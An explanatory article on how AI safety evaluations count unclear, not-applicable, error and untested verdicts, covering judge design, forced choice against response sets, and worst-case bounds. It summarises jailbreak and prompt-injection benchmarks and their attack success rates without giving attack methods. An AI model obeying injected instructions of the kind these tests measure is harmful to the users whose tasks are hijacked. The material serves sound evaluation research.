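# Unclear and Not-Applicable Verdicts in AI Safety Evaluations: How They Are Counted and Reported

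## What a verdict is, and which cases are neither pass nor fail

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm. A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a crime, or hide an instruction in an email to see whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, with tools such as a browser or a mail account) obeys it. Developers test their own models, and government institutes, auditors and academics also run these tests. Most readers see the result as a single percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that the chatbot helped with or the share of attacks that worked.

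The percentage is calculated from a count of cases. A case is one test given once to one system, either a prompt with its response or one run of an agent on a task. Testers also call a case a "test item", "sample" or "example", according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network in which nine countries and the European Union pool their work on measuring AI. A judge labels each case, and that label is the verdict. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for a fixed pattern, or a second language model that follows written grading instructions (a rubric).

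A judge also needs a criterion, a statement of what counts as a pass and what counts as a fail, and its wording can change the count. In *MetaPI*, a toolkit for testing agents against hidden instructions, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) count many of their attacks as successful once the agent requests the malicious action with the right details, even if the action never goes through. A tester who waited for the action to take effect might count fewer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers who attack AI systems seldom present systematic criteria for success, and that without them it makes little sense to ask how accurate a judge is.

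Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe each step from individual cases to final counts in *Who Judges the Judges?*. They compiled 538 risky questions and statements in Chinese, disguised them in 21 ways (such as role-play, codes and text cut into fragments) to get another 8,877, and put all 9,415 to four language models, for a total of 37,660 cases. Three other language models judged each response. Their label stood provisionally if all three agreed, and a fourth model decided if they didn't. Human experts then inspected a sample, ranging from 20% of the unanimous cases to 80% of those on which all three judges gave different answers, and their labels replaced the models' labels in the cases they inspected. The final tally was 30,116 safe, 7,079 unsafe and 465 disputed.

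To turn this into a rate, someone has to choose what to divide by. Yang and colleagues divide the unsafe responses by the safe and unsafe ones together. Pooled over the four models, their counts give

7,079 / (30,116 + 7,079) = 7,079 / 37,195 ≈ 19.0%.

That fraction leaves out the 465 disputed cases. If the denominator included all 37,660 cases, the same 7,079 unsafe responses would come to 18.8%. The difference is small because only about 1.2% of the cases are disputed. But every rate still depends on a choice of denominator, whether or not its publisher states it.

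### Unclear, not applicable, error and untested

People who test websites for accessibility to disabled users named the results that are neither pass nor fail years ago. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, developed a vocabulary so that their tools could exchange results. W3C's *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema* divides every result into four parts: who or what ran the test, what they tested, the criterion they tested it against, and the outcome. The outcome is passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable or untested. The schema allows any subject and any set of criteria, so it can be applied to AI systems with little difficulty.

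EARL never became a full standard. W3C published it as a Note because the working group's charter ran out and too few tools had implemented the schema. W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026), which is a full Recommendation, uses the same five values and defines them more precisely. Each ACT rule first describes which parts of a web page it applies to, and if a page has no such part, the outcome is "inapplicable".

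None of the five fits a crash. In April 2007 Jeremy Carroll of Hewlett-Packard wrote to the group's mailing list that he was using EARL to report tests of his own software, which occasionally crashed, and that he could find no code for this. Carroll (2007) mentioned "earl:disaster" as a possible name but did not ask for a new code. He raised the problem as background to a different comment, and guessed that the difference between a crash and a fail was unimportant for testing purposes.

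The guess was probably right for his tests, because a program that crashes has not done its job, and neither has one that gives the wrong output. In a safety test, though, a fail means the system did something it should not have, and a crash by itself is not evidence of that. AI testers therefore need a sixth label, "error".

| Label | What happened in the case | W3C's value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The system met the safety standard | passed |
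| Fail | The system breached the safety standard | failed |
| Unclear | The test applied and the tester carried it out, but the judge could not decide between pass and fail | cannot tell |
| Not applicable | The condition the test is about never arose, so there was nothing to pass or fail | inapplicable |
| Error | The system under test, the test environment or the judge broke down, so no verdict came out | none |
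| Untested | Nobody ran the case | untested |

"Unclear" is a little narrower than W3C's "cannot tell", which also covers doubt about whether the test applied. If the log of an agent's run does not show whether the agent read a planted email, the W3C verdict would be "cannot tell". A tester of AI systems does better to note what the doubt is about, because a fuller log could change the verdict to pass, fail or not applicable.

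*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of language models as safety judges, includes an audit with both unclear cases and errors. Two human annotators labelled 200 responses and could answer "cannot judge". The annotator whose label normally settled disagreements could not judge 7 of them. The language model Claude Opus 5.5, judging the same 200 responses, returned no verdict for 8. The annotator had looked at the 7 responses and could not decide how to label them, but a missing verdict does not show that the model did the same. The model may have refused to judge, run out of space for its answer or hit a technical fault.

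Untested cases are easy to forget because they don't appear in the results. If a tester plans 1,000 cases and the budget runs out after 700, a rate calculated over those 700 doesn't show that another 300 were planned. Leaving them out is harmless if the cases were run in random order, but it can skew the rate if the hard cases came last.

### Refusals, partial compliance and low confidence

A refusal is something the system did, so the judge can give it a definite verdict. In a safety test, refusing a harmful request is normally a pass. Some testers nevertheless group refusals with technical failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect hidden instructions in web pages, excludes failed, refused and malformed responses together from its accuracy figures, except where it explicitly counts a refusal as a warning. The exclusion is understandable because the model's job is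 to classify a page, and a refusal is not a classification. But a detector that refuses to classify hostile pages has a different problem from one that lost its connection, and a reader who sees only the combined exclusion cannot tell how often each occurred.

Partial compliance is a degree of failure. The judge can see what the system did but must decide how much of it counts. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), researchers sorted 14,560 agent runs by two judging methods. The methods nearly agreed on how many attacks fully succeeded, with 819 runs (5.6%) by the first and 772 (5.3%) by the second. They differed much more on partial compliance, with 298 runs (2.0%) by the first and 1,060 (7.3%) by the second. The share of runs in which the attack had at least some influence was therefore 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the method. None of this difference comes from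 cases marked unclear, since both methods gave definite answers.

A judge can reach a definite verdict with low confidence. Some judges return a probability, and if any score above 50% counts as a fail, a response scored at 55% fails. It is unclear only if the tester sets aside a middle band of scores that count as neither pass nor fail. *Jev-as-a-Reward* uses such a band and sends the responses in it to a second judge. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol judged the audited responses from the band, it resolved some of the doubt by catching 8 of the 9 harmful ones, though it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Confident verdicts can be wrong too. The original judge confidently missed 10 other harmful responses in the audit, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught only one of them.

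### Four cases to classify

Suppose a user asks how to do something dangerous and gets two paragraphs of vague generalities. If an answer fails only when it gives usable detail, and this one plainly gives none, it passes, however evasive it reads. If one sentence might help a person who already knew half the method, and the judge cannot tell whether that counts as usable detail, the case is unclear. Disguised requests can also cause doubt. In the Chinese benchmark, all 465 disputed labels were on disguised queries, and 365 of them were on queries that used one of two disguises involving encoded text.

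Suppose an agent is asked to pay a bill, and an attacker has planted an email with hostile instructions in the user's inbox. The agent pays the bill without opening the email. This run is not applicable if the test measures whether the agent obeys hostile instructions that it reads, but it is a pass if the test measures whether the user comes to harm. Both are valid things to measure, but the tester has to choose one before counting the results.

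If the hostile text reached the model and the agent carried on regardless, the run is a pass on either question. In the DeepSeek assessment, 21.6% of runs under one judging method ended with the hostile text delivered, no explicit refusal, and no sign that the attack had fully or partly succeeded. Counting undelivered attacks together with such runs can make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.0% on a set of personal-assistant tasks for an agent protected by a defence called CaMeL. They caution that CaMeL's results also reflect limits on getting the attack text to the agent, so some of the attacks behind that figure may never have arrived. The same agent scored 33.7% on its ordinary work, against 82.5% with no defence.

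When a response is empty, the tester has to check the log to find out why. If the connection dropped, the case is an error. If the model finished normally and wrote nothing, the empty response is the system's own behaviour and can receive a verdict. Yang and colleagues had three empty responses and labelled them safe, as refusals, because the responses gave no harmful assistance. They add that this label does not mean an empty answer is helpful.

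*Unreadable judge output.* A language model acting as judge may write a long deliberation without stating a grade in the required form. This is the judge's error, and the response under test could be harmful or innocent. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the guidance for the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute, treats unreadable output differently depending on which model produced it. It counts an answer as incorrect if the model under test ignored the requested format, but gives the case no verdict if the grader did. The distinction is useful because the tester can send the same response to a judge again without rerunning the system. If a judge writes "cannot decide" in the required form, the case is unclear, not an error.

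### Two senses of "failure"

In a test of safety behaviour, a failure is a breach, such as when a chatbot explains how to commit a crime or an agent obeys an attacker. Other tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. In these tests, a failure means the model could not do the task, so a high failure rate is good news. NAAIMES separates these capability evaluations from attacks on a system's safeguards and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

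The same event can be labelled differently in a test of harmful requests and in a capability test. A refusal is a pass in the first but an unfinished task in the second, where it may hide an ability that the model has. For this reason, NAAIMES suggests that an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts to reduce refusals. Labels for empty responses also differ. Yang and colleagues call them safe, while UK AISI treats them as missing answers and scores them zero by default. In a test of dangerous capability, that zero is reassuring too, even though it looks like a failure. Counting doubtful cases as failures is therefore cautious when failure means a breach, but lenient when failure means that the model could not do the harmful thing.

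"Failure" can also mean that the attack failed. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of hostile instructions planted in search results, reports 1,248 judgments, of which 1,200 are marked "failure" in this sense, 48 are unresolved and none is a confirmed hijack. A reader who took these for failures of the system would conclude that it broke down in 96% of cases, although no judgment confirmed a breach. The 48 unresolved judgments come from four ambiguously worded cases that recur across every combination of model, prompt and condition. Filtering the search results removed the hostile instruction from 83 of 104 contexts but left these judgments unresolved.

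It is safer to keep "failure" for a breach of the safety standard and to write "failed the task" in capability tests. An attack success rate is then the failure rate of a test in which someone tries to make the system misbehave.

### Four treatments

A tester who has cases without a pass or a fail, and who wants to publish a rate, can treat them in four ways:

- **Count them as failures.** They join both the top and the bottom of the fraction.
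- **Count them as passes.** They join the bottom only.
- **Exclude them.** They leave both the top and the bottom.
- **Report them separately.** The tester prints the number of cases under each label next to the rate.

Folding in means counting such cases as passes or failures, so that they disappear into the single rate. Testers can combine separate reporting with any of the other treatments, and they may treat unclear cases one way and errors another. Yang and colleagues use all four treatments in one benchmark. They count the three empty responses as safe, leave the 465 disputed cases out of the unsafe-response rate, and report the number of disputed cases. When an automated judge they are auditing answers "disputed", they calculate that judge's scores twice, once counting the answer as safe and once as unsafe.

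## How judges produce unclear verdicts, and what happens when they must choose

Many judges cannot give an unclear verdict because their instructions allow only pass or fail. A judge in doubt must still pick one, and the failure rate then doesn't distinguish the doubtful case from an easy one. Two judges that are unsure about the same cases but tend to resolve them differently will report different failure rates for the same system.

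### Where the doubt comes from

Judges are sometimes unsure of a verdict because the criterion is vague. A rule against giving "meaningful help" with a crime, for example, doesn't define how much help is meaningful. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, calls a task vague when it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Two careful judges can agree on everything a response contains and still give it opposite verdicts because they define the concept differently. Showing them more of the transcript won't resolve the disagreement, so the tester has to rewrite the criterion, for instance by stating that help is meaningful if it names a specific tool or quantity.

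Even a precise criterion leaves some responses borderline, such as an answer that gives most of a working method but garbles one step. Rewording the criterion moves the border, but other responses will then lie close to it. The number of borderline responses also depends on the system, since a chatbot that either refuses flatly or complies fully produces few.

In other cases the judge lacks evidence. An agent's log may show that the agent sent an email but not what the email said. A correct verdict exists, and a judge with a fuller log would probably reach it. A single message can also lack necessary context. The workshop paper calls a task ambiguous if an instruction does not give enough context to infer what the speaker wants. A question about opening a locked car could come from its owner or from a thief, and if the criterion depends on the user's intent, the judge cannot reach a verdict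 from the question alone.

A panel can produce an unclear verdict even when every judge is certain. If two judges are sure that a response is safe and a third is sure that it isn't, the tester may take the majority verdict, ask another judge, or mark the case unclear. The outcome also depends on who sits on the panel. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a system called jury learning, in which content moderators choose whose views a model should reflect when it rates comments. The choice of jury changed the decision on toxicity 14% of the time. That figure applies to online comment moderation and doesn't estimate the effect in AI safety tests, where testers also have to decide whom to ask.

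Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models acting as judges often give different scores to the same text on different runs, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. A split between three models may therefore reveal little about the case. A tester can check by running the case through each model several times. If each model repeats its own verdict, the models really do disagree. If a model's verdict varies from run to run, it may be inconsistent on this case only or on every case, and a few reruns on easy cases would help to tell which.

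### Forced choice and response sets

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a judge thinks of a case from the label the judge gives when only one is allowed. They call the usual instruction to pick exactly one label "forced choice". A judge can instead be asked for a "response set", which is every label that could reasonably apply. In a pass-or-fail test, the response set can be only fail, only pass, or both.

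The model then connects the two formats. For each response set, it gives the probability that a judge who would have marked that set picks each label under forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues call the table of these probabilities the forced-choice translation matrix. With two labels it has only one unknown number, *d*, the probability that a judge who finds both labels reasonable picks "fail":

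| | Only fail is reasonable | Only pass is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks fail | 1 | 0 | *d* |
| Judge picks pass | 0 | 1 | 1 − *d* |

Multiplying the matrix by the shares of the three response sets gives the forced-choice result:

share of fail labels = share of "only fail" + *d* × share of "both".

Guerdan and colleagues apply this to the raters of a single item. In their example, 30% of raters find both labels reasonable and are equally likely to pick either, so each label gets 15 percentage points from them. The same arithmetic works for a whole test if *d* is the average over the doubtful cases.

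Suppose two judges each read the same 1,000 responses and have the same view of every one. They think that 100 clearly fail, 800 clearly pass and 100 could reasonably go either way. Judge A is wary and calls 80% of the doubtful responses failures. Judge B wants firm proof of harm and calls only 10% of them failures. Under forced choice they report

Judge A: (100 + 0.8 × 100) / 1,000 = 18%

Judge B: (100 + 0.1 × 100) / 1,000 = 11%.

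If each judge marked a different chatbot, a reader comparing the results could conclude that one chatbot was much safer, even though the judges saw no difference between the chatbots. If the tester had asked for response sets, both judges would have returned the same counts, and the reader could have seen that the failure rate was between 10% and 20%.

Nobody can undo this mixing from the labels alone. Suppose Judge C thinks that 60 responses clearly fail and 100 could go either way, and picks "fail" for half of the doubtful ones. Judge C then reports 11%, as Judge B does, even though they disagree about 40 responses that B considers clear failures. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, forced-choice labels determine the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the judge has a separate option for every possible response set. In a yes-or-no task, the tester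 can achieve this by adding a "maybe" option and telling the judge to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

In a safety test, that third option is the unclear verdict, but the instruction needs to be a little wider than theirs. A judge who cannot see what an agent's email contained may believe that exactly one verdict is right and not know which. Telling judges to answer "unclear" whenever they cannot rule out either verdict would cover both this case and cases where the criterion is vague.

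The model also bears on how testers choose a judge. The common method is to collect forced-choice labels from people and pick the language model that matches them most often. Suppose the human raters in the example have the same view as Judges A and B and call 80% of the doubtful cases failures, as Judge A does. If each rater and judge decides doubtful cases independently, Judge A matches the humans on

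0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them, while Judge B matches on

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%.

Over all 1,000 cases, Judge A scores 96.8% and Judge B scores 92.6%. A hypothetical Judge D, who gets 30 of the clear cases wrong but marks doubtful ones "fail" as often as the humans do, scores 93.8%. That is higher than Judge B, who got every clear case right.

### The toxicity experiment

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. They built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with at least three human ratings per item. In the August 2025 version of the paper, eight commercial language models acted as judges. Each model rated every item ten times in each format, so the researchers could estimate both its forced choices and its response sets.

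When forced to choose one label, the models differed widely in how they resolved uncertain cases. The researchers estimated the probability, β, that a model that picked the negative label under forced choice would include the positive label in its response set. In the worked example, β for the label "fail" is 20/820, or about 2%, for Judge A and 90/890, or about 10%, for Judge B. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimates for real models ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

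The toxicity task used Civil Comments, a set of online comments with human ratings, and treated each comment as if an AI system had written it. Judges had to support a decision to allow or suppress the comment. Under the usual forced-choice comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight. When the researchers used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's were.

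The final version by Guerdan and colleagues, in the NeurIPS proceedings, covers nine models. They report in the abstract that the usual method can lead to choosing a judge that performs up to 31% worse. A ranking they published with their code has yet another winner, GPT o3-Mini, which came only fourth under forced choice. The identity of the winning model is therefore not a reliable finding, and newer models have replaced most of these anyway. In both rankings, however, the judge that came first using response sets did not come first in the usual comparison.

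The word "favoured" needs a serious caveat, because the human raters gave only forced choices and nobody knows what response sets they would have marked. Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed these sets by assuming a value of β for the humans, and repeated the analysis over the range of values they had measured in the models. The experiment therefore only simulates how people settle doubt, though it measures how models do. The results depend heavily on the assumed β. In an earlier version of the paper, with five judges, Mistral Small's consistency was 90% worse than Claude Sonnet 3.5's when β was set to zero, which means that no human who chose "not toxic" also thought "toxic" reasonable.

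However, a zero is hard to believe for this dataset. The earlier version explains that the public ratings can be sorted into "very toxic", "toxic", and a last group that combines "not toxic" with "hard to say". Some raters had reported doubt, and the published data grouped their answers with "not toxic". When the researchers reconstructed response sets from such data, they found more toxicity than the forced choices showed.

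The wrong judge can distort a published rate as well as individual decisions. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Although fluency is not a safety property, testers calculate an attack success rate in the same way, by counting the responses with some property. The problem did not arise on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the same judge did best on both agreement and estimating the rate.

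The paper's method for correcting existing forced-choice data requires fairly little new labeling. A tester collects both forced-choice and response-set labels for about 100 items, estimates the translation matrix from them, and applies it to the rest. In the experiments, this selected judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. The correction may be unnecessary if human raters seldom find a second label reasonable. When β for the humans was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of human labels with the judge's answer, did nearly as well as the response-set measure. Simple label matching did worse even when β was small.

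With response sets, the tester decides how to settle the doubt. Guerdan and colleagues count an item as toxic if the share of raters who marked "toxic" as reasonable reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose that of ten raters, three mark only "toxic", two mark both labels and five mark only "not toxic". Half of them consider "toxic" reasonable, so the comment is toxic at a 40% threshold and not toxic at 60%. A content moderator who would rather remove too much can choose the lower threshold and say so. Under forced choice, the two raters who marked both labels would have settled their doubt by private habit.

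### Strict and lenient labels for the same run

Rating toxicity is different from judging whether an AI agent acted safely. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". Their main source was ASSEBench, a benchmark whose safety section contains 1,476 such records. People labelled every record twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record ambiguous if its two labels differ, which happens in about 10% of the benchmark.

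An ambiguous case in this sense need not be unclear, because the same run can obviously break a strict rule and be obviously acceptable under a lenient one. The "ambiguous" label means that the verdict depends on how strict the standard is, and a judge becomes unsure only if the policy doesn't specify this. If the strict label is always the harsher of the two, moving from the lenient standard to the strict one raises the failure rate by about 10 percentage points, even though the agents' behavior is the same.

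Weng and colleagues drew 300 cases from ASSEBench, half of them ambiguous, and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. Their main judges were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, small models of the kind testers use to mark many records. The researchers rewrote the safety policy in several ways and looked for verdicts that flipped. Some rewrites deliberately changed the standard, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Others kept the meaning and changed only the sentence structure, the synonyms or the position of an exception. Three human annotators checked that these rewrites were equivalent. To allow for ordinary noise, the researchers also ran each judge three times on the same prompt.

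Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost all the flips went from unsafe to safe. The verdicts evidently depended on what the policy said. These percentages would probably be lower in an ordinary test, because the sample contained far more ambiguous cases than the benchmark as a whole. But rewriting the policy without changing its meaning also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the level of noise. For three of the four models, the rewrite that flipped the most verdicts only moved the exceptions to a section at the front. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the failure rate may have moved by less than 9.1 points, but many individual verdicts still depended on the policy's layout.

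Between 18% and 43% of these flips were on unambiguous cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that the researchers added as a check, the figure was 31%. Random variation may explain those flips, because the model flipped no more often under these rewrites than when it was given the same prompt again.

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that rerunning a judge and marking every unstable verdict as unclear would also mislabel a good number of clear cases. The problem would be worse in an ordinary test, where clear cases are more common than in their balanced sample. If nine cases in ten are clear and a judge flips twice as often on ambiguous cases as on clear ones, more than 80% of its flips will still be on clear cases.

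### Judges that may answer "unclear"

A tester can let judges admit doubt by adding "unclear" to the permitted answers. How judges use it depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Answer 'unclear' if you are not certain" allows the option for anything short of certainty, while "Answer 'unclear' only if the record supports both verdicts" requires a reason in the record. Guerdan and colleagues recommend defining the option unambiguously, because otherwise judges follow their own habits, and some say "unclear" where others would guess.

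Weng and colleagues didn't give their judges an "unclear" option, so their experiment does not measure how wording affects its use. But if moving an exception can change a verdict from safe to unsafe, it could plausibly also move cases in and out of "unclear". A tester can check this by rerunning a few hundred cases with an equivalent instruction and comparing the number of unclear verdicts and which cases received them. If the number stays at 50 but most of the cases have changed, the label reflects noise.

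The tester can also set a confidence threshold and count every verdict below it as unclear. Weng and colleagues point to a framework called Trust-or-Escalate, in which a judge abstains when its confidence is low and which offers provable guarantees. In general, setting a threshold requires a sample of cases that people have already labelled. The tester tries several thresholds and records, for each one, how many cases the judge still decides and how often those decisions match the human labels. With 1,000 applicable cases and invented figures, the result might look like this:

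| Confidence the judge needs to decide | Cases decided | Decisions that match the human label | Coverage | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 900 | 100% | 90% |
| 70% | 900 | 846 | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 700 | 679 | 70% | 97% |

Accuracy rises as coverage falls. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% removes 100 decisions, of which 54 were right, little better than chance. Raising it from 70% to 90% removes another 200, but 167 of those were right. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided cases. If people will judge them again, they have 200 more cases to review. If the tester intends to drop them, the published rate excludes 167 correct verdicts to avoid 33 mistakes.

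The last column also has a margin of error. With 21 mismatches in 700 decisions, the tester can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below roughly 4.3%, provided that later cases resemble the labelled ones. With 2 mismatches in 70 decisions, the limit would be about 9%. A tester who tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the one that looks best needs a stricter calculation, because a threshold may look good by luck.

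Such a calculation is meant to ensure agreement with people. If those people had to pick one label for every case, part of that agreement is about how to guess, and the threshold has the same problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe. A threshold also doesn't help with confident mistakes, like those the original judge made in the *Jev-as-a-Reward* audit.

Panels can abstain too, by returning "unclear" whenever their members disagree. This finds some doubtful cases and misses others. Suppose three judges all behave like Judge B, who picks "fail" for only 10% of the cases that could go either way. If they decide independently, all three will answer "pass" in

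0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of the doubtful cases, and the panel will report those as unanimous passes. Judges who lean neither way would disagree much more often, in 75% of the same cases. A panel's disagreement rate therefore depends on its members' shared leanings as well as on how doubtful the cases are. In the notes to their code, Guerdan and colleagues make a related point about human panels. Collecting several forced choices for each item is better than collecting one, but it still doesn't recover the labels that each person considered reasonable and did not pick.

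### Will judges use "unclear" to avoid hard cases?

One objection to allowing "unclear" verdicts is that judges will overuse them. A judge that answers "unclear" whenever a case requires thought can be right about all the others and still fail to decide the hard cases, which are what the tester needs it for. Guerdan and colleagues address a similar objection to response sets, which let raters mark more than one label, that the sets will be uninformative if raters keep marking several. They reply that forcing a single choice hides the uncertainty without removing it, whereas response sets let the tester decide openly how to settle it.

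The reply is right about forced choice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a judge marks both labels on every case, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the tester can't tell whether the cases were impossible to decide or the judge didn't work through them. The option is worth having only if judges use it selectively, which testers can measure by mixing in cases with indisputable verdicts and counting how many the judge marks unclear. If a judge marks 2 of 100 such cases unclear, there is little to worry about. If it marks 30, either the instruction is too loose or the judge isn't working through the cases.

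It is less certain how the option affects human raters' workload. The August 2025 paper warns that response sets may take more mental effort and so cost more money. The notes to the code suggest that effort may fall when there are only two labels, because a rater no longer has to agonise over the choice, and is more likely to rise when there are many. Guerdan and colleagues leave the question to further research, but they report that hasty, error-prone response sets can still be used to rank candidate judges reliably, since the same human errors affect every candidate. Measuring how good any one judge is still requires careful raters.

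Testers should also check for the opposite fault. They can take a run with a known verdict, delete the part of the log that proves it, and submit the rest to the judge. A judge that still returns a confident "pass" is guessing, so its low count of unclear verdicts doesn't show that it judges well.

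## Counting unclear verdicts as failures or as passes

A tester whose judge marks some cases unclear still has to decide what those cases do to the failure rate. Let *f* be the number of failures, *p* the number of passes and *u* the number of unclear cases, all among cases where the test applied. A single rate can then come from any of three formulas:

Count unclear cases as passes: f / (f + p + u)

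Exclude unclear cases: f / (f + p)

Count unclear cases as failures: (f + u) / (f + p + u).

Excluding unclear verdicts always gives a failure rate between the other two. This rate is at least as high as the one from counting unclear verdicts as passes, because both have *f* as the numerator and exclusion divides by fewer cases. It is no higher than the one from counting them as failures, because f × (f + p + u) is never larger than (f + u) × (f + p). The second product is larger by u × p, so these two rates are equal if u or p is zero.

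The lowest and highest rates are the bounds, and the gap between them is u / (f + p + u), the share of applicable cases that are unclear. If 5% of applicable cases are unclear, the bounds are 5 percentage points apart, regardless of how many of the other cases are failures or passes.

Excluding unclear verdicts seldom gives a failure rate midway between the lower bound, which counts them all as passes, and the upper bound, which counts them all as failures. The excluded rate is above the lower bound by the excluded rate times the gap between the two bounds. If 7% of the decided cases are failures, exclusion therefore gives a rate only 7% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. Excluding unclear cases gives almost the same figure as counting them all as passes when failures are rare, and a figure close to counting them all as failures when attacks succeed 90% of the time.

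### Two models, two rankings

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 cases to each of two models. The counts are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 60 | 80 |
| Pass | 800 | 850 |
| Unclear | 90 | 20 |
| Not applicable | 50 | 50 |
| **Rate if unclear counts as a pass** | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| **Rate if unclear cases are excluded** | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| **Rate if unclear counts as a failure** | 15.8% | 10.5% |

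The denominator is 950 after removing the 50 not-applicable cases, except under exclusion, where it is the number of decided cases. Model A ranks as safer under two of the rules and Model B under the third, although the models' behaviour is the same in every row.

The counts can settle the ranking only if the models' ranges don't overlap. Writing N for the number of applicable cases, A has the lower failure rate whatever the unclear cases really are if

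(f_A + u_A) / N_A < f_B / N_B,

that is, if A's highest possible rate is below B's lowest. Here A's highest rate is 15.8% and B's lowest is 8.4%, so the condition fails. It also fails with the letters swapped, since B could be as high as 10.5% and A as low as 6.3%.

The tester can still work out how the comparison depends on the unclear cases. If fewer than 20 of A's 90 unclear cases are failures, A has fewer failures than B even if all of B's unclear cases are passes. If more than 40 are failures, B has fewer even if all 20 of its unclear cases are failures. From 20 to 40, the result also depends on how many of B's unclear cases are failures. If the same share of unclear cases were failures in both models, the models would tie when that share was about 29%.

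Adjudication should therefore start with A's cases. If a second, more careful judge passes 75 of A's 90 unclear cases and leaves the other 15 unclear, A's highest possible rate drops to 75/950, or 7.9%. That is below B's 8.4%, so nobody has to review B's cases.

Overlapping ranges can overstate the doubt about a ranking when all the unclear cases have the same cause. Suppose they all depend on one vague clause in the criterion. Any reading of that clause applies to both models, so A can't get the harsh reading while B gets the mild one. Only two results are possible, 6.3% against 8.4% or 15.8% against 10.5%. The ranking still depends on the clause here, but with other counts it might not.

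### Worst-case bounds

Economists and statisticians have studied the same calculation for data with missing values, and they call the results worst-case bounds. The wider subject is partial identification, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that the bounds are called worst-case because they involve no assumptions about the missing values and so give the widest range consistent with the data.

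The economist Charles Manski did much to develop the method. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the bounds by splitting the population into people whose outcome a researcher observed and people whose outcome is missing. For a failure rate, the split is

overall rate = (rate among decided cases × share decided) + (rate among unclear cases × share unclear).

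We can calculate every term on the right-hand side from the data except the rate among unclear cases. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and these two extremes give the lower and upper bounds. For Model A, the decided cases contribute 7.0% × 90.5% = 6.3%, and the unclear ones add between 0 and 9.5 percentage points. The distance between the bounds is the share of missing outcomes, as in the formulas above.

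A researcher has to add an assumption to get a single number. Excluding the unclear cases, for instance, gives the true rate only if they fail as often as the decided ones. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. This is a reason to calculate the bounds before adding assumptions, so that readers can see how much of the final figure came from the data.

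The main objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a conservative analysis of this kind in 1954 for surveys in which some people don't answer, but Manski recounts that Cochran later thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, also reports that Cochran gave up on worst-case bounds because they are often very conservative.

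The objection is weaker in AI testing because a tester can usually narrow the range. A survey researcher may never reach the people who didn't reply, but the tester still has the 90 responses from Model A. At ten minutes each, a careful reviewer could go through them in 15 hours. If the evidence is missing, reviewing won't help, and the tester has to rerun the cases with better logging or accept the range.

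Extra information can also narrow the range. In one of Manski's examples, data on the patients of three clinicians put the chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Three teams that test the same system on random samples from the same pool of cases, with the same criterion, could combine their bounds in this way. The combined range can be much narrower than any one team's, but it depends on the assumption that the teams measured the same thing.

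Worst-case bounds assume that every definite verdict is correct, so they don't account for errors in those verdicts. If 8 of Model A's 800 passes should have been failures, the true rate could be as high as 158/950, or 16.6%, which is above the upper bound. When a verdict is unclear because the criterion is vague, there may be no true verdict to find. The range then covers the rates that different readings of the criterion would produce.

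### Bounds and confidence intervals

A confidence interval deals with a different uncertainty. The 950 applicable cases are a sample of the situations a model might face, and another sample would give a somewhat different count. For a rate *r* from *n* independent cases, the usual approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

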